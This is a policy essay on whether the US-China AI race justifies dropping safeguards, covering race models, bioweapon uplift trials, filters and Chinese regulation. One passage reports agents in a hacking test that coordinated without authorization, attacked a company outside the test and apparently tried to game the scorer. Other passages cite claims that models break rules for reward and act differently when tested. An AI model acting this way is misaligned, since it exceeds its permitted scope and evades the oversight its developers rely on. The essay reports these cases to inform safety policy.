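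Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins safely, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the rival can overtake only by setting its safety below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Overtaking is worth just under s − Δ to the rival, which is its chance of success. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the rival then gets 1 − e. The rival stays behind as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. So the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. The paper gives the same formula, but with a one-sentence reason instead of the algebra.

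With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the rival could win with safety just under 0.3. It would take that nearly 30 percent chance of success because losing is worth nothing to it. At e = 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6, which cuts the chance of disaster to 40 percent. The rival could still overtake with safety just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because staying behind is already worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3.

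Halving the enmity therefore improves safety as much as doubling the lead. The race adds danger without changing the winner, because the more capable team wins in every case and would have won without any risk if both teams had maintained complete safety.

More teams raise the risk of disaster. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every team knows every team's capability, and e = 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. American developers also race one another, so some of the pressure to cut corners would remain without competition from China.

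Surprisingly, the paper finds that information about capabilities adds to the danger. By its formulas, if two teams have enmity e = 1 and capabilities spread between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. It is 33 percent when each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent when everyone knows everything. A team that learns it is nearly level with a rival has a strong reason to cut safety, while a team that can't tell has to choose a level of safety that makes sense on average. (When enmity and the spread of capabilities are both low, full information can be safer than private information, though ignorance is still safest.) This is a reason to be uneasy about frequent public measurements of the lead, but not a reason to hide safety procedures, because the teams in the model learn only about capabilities.

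The most doubtful assumption is that each gain in safety takes away an equal amount of speed. Complete safety lowers a team's score by a full point, more than three times the 0.3 lead in the example. Most of the safeguards discussed earlier would use up only days of a lead of months. If complete safety lowered the score by only a quarter of a point, a leader ahead by 0.3 could be completely safe and still beat a rival that took no precautions. The paper partly allows for this, since skimping on safety helps a team less when capabilities vary widely. But the assumption could also be too optimistic, because nobody knows how to make a system much smarter than people completely safe, however much speed a team gives up. So the model is a poor guide to reporting rules, but a better guide to a contest in which the main safety problem is unsolved and would take years to solve.

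### A rule for weighing lead against risk

We need only a few quantities to judge one safeguard. Let disaster be worth 0 to the United States, winning 1, and a safe Chinese victory w. Let d be the chance of disaster and q the chance of losing the lead if there is no disaster. The expected value is (1 − d)(1 − q(1 − w)). The first factor is the chance of avoiding disaster, and the second is the average value of the outcome if there is no disaster.

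Write 1 for the world with the safeguard and 0 for the world without it. The safeguard is worth keeping if

(1 − d₁)(1 − q₁(1 − w)) > (1 − d₀)(1 − q₀(1 − w)).

The numbers in this illustration are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates. Suppose w is 0.3, the safeguard cuts the chance of disaster from 10 to 5 percent, and the chance of losing the lead without it is 10 percent. Going without the safeguard is then worth 0.9 × 0.93, or 0.837. Keeping it is worth 0.95 × (1 − 0.7q₁), where q₁ is the chance of losing the lead with the safeguard. That is higher until q₁ reaches about 17 percent. With these numbers, the United States should accept up to seven extra points of risk to its lead in return for five points less risk of disaster.

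The table shows the highest chance of losing the lead at which the safeguard still pays, starting from 10 percent in each case.

| Chance of disaster, without and with the safeguard | w = 0 | w = 0.3 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent and 0.5 percent | 10.5 | 10.7 | 12.5 |
| 10 percent and 9 percent | 11.0 | 11.5 | 15.4 |
| 10 percent and 5 percent | 14.7 | 17.0 | 35.8 |
| 20 percent and 10 percent | 20.0 | 24.8 | 64.4 |

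As a rough rule, a safeguard is worth adopting if the rise in q, multiplied by 1 − w, is smaller than the fall in d. The race argument holds when a safeguard barely reduces the chance of disaster but greatly raises the chance of losing the lead, especially if a Chinese victory would be terrible. Suppose a one-year pause by the United States alone halved the chance of disaster from 10 to 5 percent but raised the chance of losing the lead to 60 percent. At w = 0.3, the pause would be worth 0.55, compared with 0.84 for carrying on. Carrying on would still be better at w = 0.8.

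Safeguards that cause little delay can be worthwhile even if they reduce the risk of disaster much less. Assume that losing an entire seven-month lead would raise q from 10 to 50 percent, that each lost day raises it by the same amount, and that w is 0.3. A safeguard that took four and a half days (the earlier figure for a 2 percent rise in training costs) would then have to cut the chance of disaster from 10 percent to about 9.4 percent to justify the delay. One that took a month would have to cut it to about 6 percent. It is easy to believe that a decent testing regime could achieve the first reduction, but the second would be considerably harder.

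A defender of the race argument could object that the rule assigns the same chance of disaster whoever leads, when China might be more careless. If a Chinese lead carried a 30 percent chance of disaster whatever the United States did, the limit on q₁ in the main illustration would drop only from 17 to 16 percent, because a Chinese victory was already worth so little. At w = 0.8, it would drop from 36 to about 22 percent. The objection therefore matters most to people who worry more about China's carelessness than about its power.

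### Why the chance of disaster is not zero

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company outside the test. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorized. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. By OpenAI's account, the attack ran from July 11 to 13, and the company didn't work out until July 20 that its agents had probably done it.

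*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this incident and a UK AISI incident report as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Similar behavior has appeared since, as OpenAI's September pause and its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra showed.

None of this was a disaster. The July agents were in a test that asked them to hack, people caught them, and they had no way to keep anything they took. But agents at a leading developer still did serious things together that nobody had asked for, and the developer didn't notice for a week. That is the first part of what a loss of control would involve. The rest would require more capable agents, which developers are trying to build.

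Nobody can calculate d from such incidents. No loss-of-control disaster has happened, so we can't measure how often they occur, and we don't know how many small escapes to expect for each large one. The systems that matter most don't exist yet. Tests of existing systems are less informative than they look because, as Rendall and colleagues note, frontier models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently.

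The remaining evidence is opinion. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes such as human extinction. The respondents knew no more than anyone else about how often disasters happen, and because they had chosen to work on AI, their estimates could be too high or too low. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence on power-seeking AI in 2023, concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that there is none. Incidents since then have made it harder to argue that there is no risk.

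Applying the rule also requires an estimate of how much a safeguard changes d. Developers could gather some evidence by counting how often agents leave their authorized scope with and without a given form of containment. If containment cut such episodes by nine-tenths, a large fall in the risk of loss of control would be plausible, though not proven. Until developers publish such counts, claims that a safeguard is useless or that it will prevent disaster are about equally speculative.

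### How bad a Chinese victory would be

The value of w is just as open to dispute. People who put it near zero usually hold what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. On this view, the first country to automate AI research turns its growing lead into new weapons and defenses that can stop its rivals' nuclear missiles, then forces everyone else to stop their AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* did much to spread the idea, feared that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) could make totalitarian rule permanent. That permanence pushes w toward zero, since a country can recover from an ordinary defeat.

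Aschenbrenner also argued that a healthy lead helps safety, because it gives the leader room to "cash in" some of it for extra alignment work at the critical moment. The Armstrong model supports him, since a larger Δ permits a larger s. But the argument depends on someone eventually giving up part of the lead, and a politician who says that every month counts will always have a reason not to. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would care about a safety regime once it had won, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

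Dominance may also be unattainable. In an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to treat as one: that AI could in principle give one superpower total dominance, that it would be good for the United States to have it, that the country could get it soon enough, and that trying is still the best bet once rivals react. He is most skeptical that the United States could get it soon enough. The country was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to impose the governments it wanted. If a large advantage in AI would not let the United States remake China, it would probably not let China remake the United States either, so w should be well above zero.

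How much risk a lead is worth also depends on how much worse extinction is than defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) measures the cost of catastrophe against the benefit of winning and allows it to be many times greater. Someone who thinks the loss in a catastrophe is nine times the gain from winning, and who sees no value in losing the race, should set w at 0.9. This reflects only that a world under Chinese dominance still has people in it, who might one day change their situation, but it surprises people because it sounds friendly to China. The opposite view has a precedent in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that the same reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

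Many experts reject the predictions of both dominance and extinction. They expect AI to take over a great deal of work without overturning the balance of power, a view that Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine. For them, w is fairly close to 1 and d, as defined here, is small. They have little reason to give up much for safeguards against extinction, and no reason to panic about losing a few months of lead. They would still be interested in safeguards against ordinary harms.

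### Whether racing defeats itself

The values of w and d are connected, and *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes this connection central to its case against a race to superintelligence. The paper assumes the dominance doctrine. A superintelligence that could overpower a nuclear state's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. It would give that state such an advantage only if it improved extremely fast, which is when control is hardest. So anyone who sets w near zero because AI will be all-powerful can't also set d near zero, unless they have a reason to expect control to be easy.

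They see two further dangers. Rivals might go to war to stop the project. And a government that controlled such a system would have unprecedented power over its own citizens, so winning could end the democracy it was meant to protect. In the rule, this second danger makes winning worth less than 1, which narrows the gap between winning and losing.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) similarly conclude that racing has greater downsides and smaller benefits than its supporters think. Rendall and colleagues describe a triple risk: the United States could lose the race it started, provoke a war, or lose control of what it built. Only the last danger is new, and governments have long experience with the other two.

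These arguments oppose an all-out national project, and they give less support for keeping an ordinary safeguard. Skipping an audit is a much smaller step than launching a Manhattan Project, and Katzke and Futerman say that the United States can keep a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Their reasoning still matters here because the strongest version of the race argument treats the race as urgent because of superintelligence. Anyone who makes that argument also has to accept that superintelligence is dangerous.

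The risk of war comes partly from the security dilemma, in which one state arms or builds to protect itself, another sees a threat and responds, and both end up less secure. Arbel and Tokson think talk of an AI race creates such a dilemma where there might not have been one, because each country's investment looks to the other like proof of hostile intent. The White House plan's opening words about "global dominance" are easy to read as hostile, even if they were not meant that way.

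In the worst case, a country facing permanent defeat might attack first. Katzke and Futerman reason that a rival would have to attack before the superintelligence was finished, because afterwards the rival would be helpless. It might use cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centers and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. They think a racing country could escape this danger only if its rival didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or believed it could still win.

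The last condition is in tension with the Armstrong model. A rival that still expects to win has less reason to attack, but that implies a close race, which is when the leader takes the fewest precautions. A long lead leaves more room for safety but gives the rival more reason to attack. So a longer lead may not always make the United States safer, even if nobody compromises on safety.

There are good replies to the fear of preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues take the fear seriously but point out that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might not stop a country's AI program, and that it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson note that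 many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an AI could attack.

But the fear of losing its deterrent is enough to make a state quicker to attack. The United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and visibly rapid AI self-improvement could frighten Beijing as much. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for a war to start. The danger of an attack over AI alone seems low at present, but it would grow as the dominance doctrine became more believable, so it most weakens the case of people who rely on that doctrine.

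### When both countries drop the same safeguard

The analysis so far has held China's safeguards fixed while varying those of the United States. If both countries give up the same safeguard, neither gains on the other, so the chance of losing the lead stays the same and only the chance of disaster rises. In the main illustration, the United States falls from 0.88 to 0.84.

This is the idea behind the title of Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. In the near term, he argues, weaker rules leave cyberattacks and AI-generated propaganda unchecked. In the medium term, they help dangerous biological knowledge spread, which the next section covers. In the long term, they leave governments unable to control systems more capable than people. His case is strongest where the harm crosses borders, as it would if an AI escaped. It is weaker where the harm falls only on the country that deregulated,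 because its rival might welcome that harm.

Some people argue that democracies must develop advanced AI first so that they can build in good values. Abiri replies that being first achieves little if others can soon copy the system and strip those values out. Others argue that researchers need the most advanced models to learn how to make them safe. Abiri answers that rules can allow supervised research, as they did after the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had paused some genetic experiments agreed on containment levels for resuming them. This is a good answer to anyone who treats every rule as a ban, but a long pause in training would leave researchers without newer models to study.

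The third argument is that early leads compound while safety discoveries spread freely. Abiri replies that treaties on chemical weapons and similar technologies favored the countries that complied. This is his least convincing reply, because chemical weapons, unlike AI, cannot help design their successors. A better reply is that if safety discoveries spread freely, American safety work also lowers the chance that a Chinese lab causes a disaster. For much the same reason, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

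Whether two countries can both keep a safeguard depends on what each would gain by being the only one to drop it. Suppose, in the same illustration, that the United States' chance of losing the lead would rise to 25 percent if it alone kept the safeguard and fall to 5 percent if it alone dropped it.

| | China keeps it | China drops it |
|---|---|---|
| United States keeps it | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| United States drops it | 0.87 | 0.84 |

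The United States does best to keep the safeguard if China keeps it and to drop it if China drops it. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think a race to superintelligence is one. If dropping the safeguard raised the chance of disaster only from 5 to 7 percent, dropping it while China kept it would be worth 0.90 to the United States. The United States would then drop it whatever China did, even though both countries would be better off if both kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is much harder to escape because each side gains by cheating even when it trusts the other. The more dangerous the technology is without the safeguard, the more the situation resembles a trust dilemma.

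Roussel and colleagues find both patterns in their model of a moratorium on superintelligence, along with two others. In one, catastrophe would be bad enough that each country pauses whatever the other does. In the other, which is lopsided, a leader that fears catastrophe pauses while the country behind keeps racing. Contrary to the race argument, pausing can be the leader's best choice in the model, because the leader is likely to win anyway and has more to lose from an accident. The model's assumptions favor pausing, since a pause removes all the risk and racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Two of the authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. Even so, the lopsided case is a useful correction to the idea that a safeguard makes sense only if China adopts it too.

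## The shared interest in preventing bioterrorism and large attacks

Some safeguards prevent harms that neither the United States nor China wants. If a terrorist group released a new contagious virus, it would probably reach both Chicago and Shanghai within weeks. A filter that stops the group from getting help from an American model doesn't help China catch up. On this view, competition with China is no reason to drop safeguards against mass attacks by third parties unless they cause serious delay. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists bioweapons and infrastructure hacking among the AI risks that concern both countries, though it doesn't attribute the list to either government.

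The argument works well for terrorists with contagious weapons. It is weaker when the attacker might be one of the two governments.

### Where the two countries' interests coincide

In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons. It had plenty of money and trained scientists, but it failed and killed people with nerve gas instead. It seems to have failed in large part because it lacked practical skill, and people now worry that an AI model could supply some of that skill.

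The shared interest also depends on whether the harm would spread. A pandemic harms everyone, but the damage from a toxin or a blackout stays roughly where the attack happens, and a ruthless government might not mind one that struck only its rival. Even so, no government could be confident that a terrorist group would never attack it.

The two countries' interests diverge over state weapons programs. Both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans developing and stockpiling such weapons. But the US government has questioned in its compliance reports whether China fully dismantled the program it believes China had before joining in 1984, and China denies having had one. Filters on public models would do little to restrain a program run by either government, because that government could ask a domestic developer to turn them off.

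However, those filters can restrain a rival's program. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes six cases of people using Claude for work on conventional weapons, and three of the six were in China. One user, whom Anthropic linked to Chinese military research institutions, built software for planning attacks on air defenses and changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic found and banned the accounts, but only after Claude had helped with much of the work. In a case like this, the safeguard serves American interests against Chinese ones, so someone who worries about Chinese military power should want more of this monitoring.

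The United States and China have only a partly shared interest in preventing cyberattacks. Both governments want to protect their own hospitals and power grids, but both also break into other countries' networks. Each has procedures that let its security agencies learn of software flaws before the public does, and an agency that wants to use a flaw has a reason to leave it unrepaired. The two countries share an interest in stopping criminals, such as the extortionists in Anthropic's report who broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They share much less of an interest in stopping espionage. A general agreement against "AI cyberattacks" would therefore require both governments to give up operations they value, while a filter that stops criminals from using a commercial model would not.

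### A trial with 153 novices

The value of filters against biological misuse depends partly on uplift, the ability a model adds, compared with other available tools, for a person attempting a harmful task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on this. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a real laboratory in Massachusetts. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers.

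The participants used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks modeled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how. The main test was whether they completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2 percent of that group), as did five without it (6.6 percent).

A difference of one person means very little. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79, but the data are consistent with anything from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

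Other results lean toward a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, the core task with the highest success rate, compared with 55 percent of the other group. The difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers also pooled all the tasks in a model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

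The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but it can't rule out that they doubled novices' success rate. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder, and it tested tasks in isolation. On the other hand, the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and a determined group could spend much longer learning. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, and the models have improved considerably since.

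### What developers found in 2026

Developers have become more worried about their newer models. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the developers' assessments. Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of its next threshold, which concerns helping experts create new weapons. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for biological and chemical risk. Google put Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level, though Gemini 3 Pro reached its alert level. Google added protections to both models as a precaution.

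These ratings are cautious judgments based largely on tests of what the models know. The trial shows why such tests can overstate the danger, since a model that answers an expert's question well may not be able to help a novice whose cells keep dying. But waiting for proof would mean waiting until a model had helped someone do serious harm, or until another long trial was published, by which time the models it tested would be out of date. No public laboratory trial on this scale has tested 2026 models.

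Anthropic also described five cases of researchers using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Two involved making viruses more dangerous or better adapted to mammals, one involved the virus family that includes smallpox, and two involved venoms and toxins. The users were working scientists, some connected to state or military institutions, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Anthropic withheld the countries' names. All of the research could have had medical uses, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

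Anthropic's protections had very different effects in these cases:

- A filter blocked the original requests about the chikungunya virus, which causes severe fever and joint pain. The platform the scientists used later sent refused requests to other companies' more permissive models.
- A researcher studying bird flu could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, because the filters on stronger ones would have blocked the work. Anthropic thinks this limited Claude to mostly clerical help.
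- Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on smallpox-like viruses in about an hour. The filter allowed it, partly because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.
- The filter let most of the work on venoms and toxins through by design, since its purpose is to stop novices from making known weapons.

These cases are evidence that scientists connected to foreign states want to use American models for research that could be misused, but they are weak evidence about terrorism. The two governments' interests are least likely to coincide on misuse linked to states. Anthropic also reviewed a month of activity associated with institutions of adversary states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders can't check its account, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its monitoring works. But Anthropic is also trying to sell more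 access to Claude, so it has little to gain from announcing that Claude helped with research that could be misused.

### Protection that doesn't depend on China

A filter on an American model protects Americans from people who would use that model to attack them, even if China adopts no safeguards. Refusing to build the filter until China builds one would leave Americans without that protection.

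The benefit is smaller if attackers can easily switch to another model, but it doesn't disappear. They may not know which alternative is reliable, or may lack the equipment to run it. The alternative may also be worse, as it was for the bird flu researcher. A developer that runs its own service can notice suspicious patterns and alert the authorities, which nobody can do when someone runs a downloaded model at home.

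Anthropic's current filters would delay its training by about two days even in a bad case, as calculated earlier. Under the previous section's assumptions about the harm from each lost day, that delay is worth accepting if the filters reduce the chance of disaster by about a quarter of a percentage point. This assumes that a disaster means losing everything. An attack that killed many people but left the country standing would be less bad, so the filters would have to reduce the chance of such an attack by more to justify the same delay.

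Someone who thinks AI-assisted bioterrorism is extremely unlikely could doubt that filters achieve a reduction as large as a quarter of a point. But they would also have to believe that two days matter that much to the race.

### The permissive model that arrives later

The most serious objection is that terrorists don't have to use American models. If a Chinese company releases an open-weight model of similar ability a few months later with weaker protections, the American safeguard delays terrorists by only those months. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* makes this objection even though SecureBio wants stronger safeguards. It estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months and concludes that the best closed models' protections offer "little practical security" while capable, permissive open models are freely available.

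SecureBio tested 52 models from 10 developers on 542 questions written by 15 experts with doctorates. A model should refuse to answer 398 of the questions for the general public, and the other 144 are harmless. The most cautious model refused almost all of the 398, while the least cautious refused fewer than 10 percent. The best closed models refused far more than any open-weight model, none of which refused even half. A verified scientist should be able to ask some of the 398 questions, so a low score doesn't mean that a model gives away only the most dangerous information.

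The US government found a similar pattern in a leading Chinese model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI measured whether models answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so the results may not reflect any filters that Z.ai adds to its service. This setup is suitable for assessing terrorism risk because a terrorist could run the model the same way.

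GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to help build working attacks on software in 10 tasks that didn't mention a malicious purpose. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's protections did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. According to Just Security, an older DeepSeek model complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams. The Just Security article calls for Washington to take direct action against Chinese developers, but the tests it cites are CAISI's.

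Stronger refusals would only partly solve the problem, because users can remove them from an open-weight model. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data should be harder to undo, because the model never learns it. Marshall and colleagues recommend this for the most dangerous topics.

Permissive models can also come from American companies. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an American open-weight model released in November. The company says Beam refused 64.6 percent of SecureBio's dangerous questions, more than any open model in the original test. But Reflection AI decided that Beam was safe enough to release by asking whether it would add to the risk already posed by similar open-weight models. That is a reasonable way to judge one release, but if every developer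 does it, each permissive model becomes an excuse for the next one, and the standard can only fall. The United States could stop American companies from contributing to this decline without China's cooperation, although it would also give up some of the benefits of American open models.

### How much a few months are worth

A delay of a few months may be more valuable than the objection assumes, because a safeguard that keeps attackers four months behind the frontier can do so every year as new frontier models arrive. The value of the delay depends on how much more dangerous each new generation is.

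Suppose the yearly risk from misuse of the best available model doubles every T months. If safeguards limit attackers to models that are L months old, the risk is only 2^(−L/T) of what it would be if they could use the newest model. The table shows the resulting reduction in risk, assuming that filters on new models work perfectly and that open models have no effective protections.

| Risk doubles every | 4-month delay | 6-month delay | 8-month delay |
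|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 37 percent | 50 percent | 60 percent |
| 12 months | 21 percent | 29 percent | 37 percent |
| 24 months | 11 percent | 16 percent | 21 percent |

These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody knows how fast this risk is growing and real filters aren't perfect. They do show that a short delay can be worth a lot when models are quickly becoming more dangerous, but nothing once the risk stops growing, for instance because open models can already do everything a terrorist needs. The safeguard is most valuable just before open models reach that point.

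A delay is worth more if defenders use it, but how much they can do depends on the kind of attack. With a few months' warning, they couldn't develop a vaccine against a virus nobody has seen. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the United States authorized the first vaccine 11 months later. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut that to 100 days. Success would make the world much safer, but building the factories and trial networks will take years, so a six-month delay helps only a little.

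It could do more for DNA synthesis screening. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is ordering part of a dangerous pathogen and has a good reason to want it. Many already do this, mostly voluntarily. Governments could require every supplier to screen orders and test whether the screening works. A few months would be enough to improve screening software, though probably not to pass a law. Filters and screening also support each other. SecureBio's list of the most dangerous questions includes requests for help evading screening, so a model that answers them weakens a defense that would otherwise still work.

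A delay is probably most useful for fixing software. A developer can give defenders early access to a model that is good at finding flaws, so they can fix many of those flaws before criminals get a similar model. A fix only protects a system once the owner installs it, and Anthropic describes criminals who race to attack systems after a fix is published and before owners install it. Large companies can install a fix in days, but a small hospital may take months.

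Filters on American models can no longer prevent AI attacks on some targets. Kimi K3 completed the simulated 32-step attack mentioned earlier in one of 10 attempts. UK AISI and CAISI say the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two best American models succeeded in six and seven of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't mean that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run bank. The testers do think it could attack small, poorly defended businesses on its own once somebody had given it a way in. Filters on American models can still keep stronger hacking abilities away from criminals for a while.

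### Smallpox, nuclear weapons and Biopreparat

People who think the United States and China can cooperate against mass attacks often point to the Cold War. The best example is the eradication of smallpox, which killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against the disease in 1958 and donated huge amounts of vaccine. An American, D. A. Henderson, later led the campaign at the World Health Organization, which declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. The American and Soviet governments both helped this effort while aiming nuclear missiles at each other.

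The United States and the Soviet Union also worked together to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. Their diplomats negotiated the core of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries would do without nuclear weapons while the two superpowers kept theirs. In 1977, the Soviet government told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert, and pressure from both countries apparently stopped it. This cooperation required little trust because each superpower preferred fewer nuclear states whatever the other did.

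The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a shared interest in preventing attacks doesn't guarantee compliance. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then expanded its weapons program, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. Most of Biopreparat's thousands of employees thought they were doing basic or defensive research, and Anthropic cites this history to explain why researchers may not know the purpose of their own work. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992.

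The Soviet Union proposed eradicating smallpox, but it also produced smallpox as a weapon, which it could use against a world that had stopped vaccinating. It had a real interest in ending the disease and a separate interest in being able to use it. This suggests that the harm a pandemic would do to China doesn't guarantee that China would never help spread biological weapons.

The campaign against smallpox targeted a disease, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restricted other countries. The Biological Weapons Convention required the superpowers to limit their own work in secret laboratories, and it had no inspectors. A shared effort to keep AI-assisted weapons from terrorists would resemble the first two. A promise that neither army will use AI to design pathogens would resemble the Convention, and the United States shouldn't rely on that promise without a way to verify it.

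In 1969, President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program before there was any treaty and without requiring the Soviets to do the same. The Soviets continued their program, and some of their scientists believed that the Americans were cheating too. But the United States lost little by stopping, since its nuclear weapons could deter an attack. The comparison with AI is imperfect because Nixon gave up a weapon his generals hardly wanted, while AI companies want to sell their models. The comparison fits filters against bioterrorism better than a pause in training, because filters take away almost nothing that honest customers need.

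### What China says about biological misuse

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, warns that AI could make it easier to get knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The revised version mentions terrorists and extremists. The framework is guidance, not law, but it describes nearly the same threat that American developers do.

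In Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and other leading Chinese scientists joined Western researchers in a statement of red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Biologists had already found some common ground in 2021, when Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University helped write guidelines for scientists on avoiding misuse of their research.

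Senior officials have been less specific. The Conversation reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for "a consensus-based global governance framework" for AI at the UN Security Council in September 2026. His statement is compatible with strong rules on biological misuse but doesn't commit China to any.

There is a clear gap between these warnings and the models that Chinese companies release, possibly because the companies haven't yet put much work into biological safeguards. If so, the gap could close quickly. Google changed its filters in 2026, and within three months Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous biology questions had risen by almost 30 percent, according to SecureBio, with no loss in its answers to harmless ones. A Chinese company could presumably do something similar for the services it runs itself. Outsiders could check the result by asking the model similar questions,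 so this kind of safeguard is far easier to verify than compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

Open-weight models are the harder problem because better refusals are not enough to prevent their misuse. Chinese companies would need to keep dangerous knowledge out of their best models or stop publishing the weights of models that contain it. Open models have won Chinese companies users and influence around the world, so Beijing could sincerely want to prevent bioterrorism and still decide that those benefits were too much to give up.

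## Whether China would match American safeguards

Bessent was probably right that China won't pause, but it would be wrong to say that China won't adopt safeguards in general. It already has binding rules on AI, and some are stricter than anything in American federal law. But most of these rules protect the Communist Party or ordinary consumers, and they hardly address the training of frontier models. So whether China would match an American safeguard depends a great deal on which one the United States wants matched.

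### What Chinese law asks of a developer

Trump's claim in November that "China has no guardrails" is false. Three sets of binding rules affect developers most:

- Registration. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion must first assess its security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.
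- Labeling. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and hidden labels in the files themselves.
- Human-like services. Rules that took effect on July 15, 2026, cover AI companions and other services that imitate a person. The CAC's draft of December 2025 would have made providers remind users to take a break after two hours and have a human take over if a user talked of suicide. As the final rules approached, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents.

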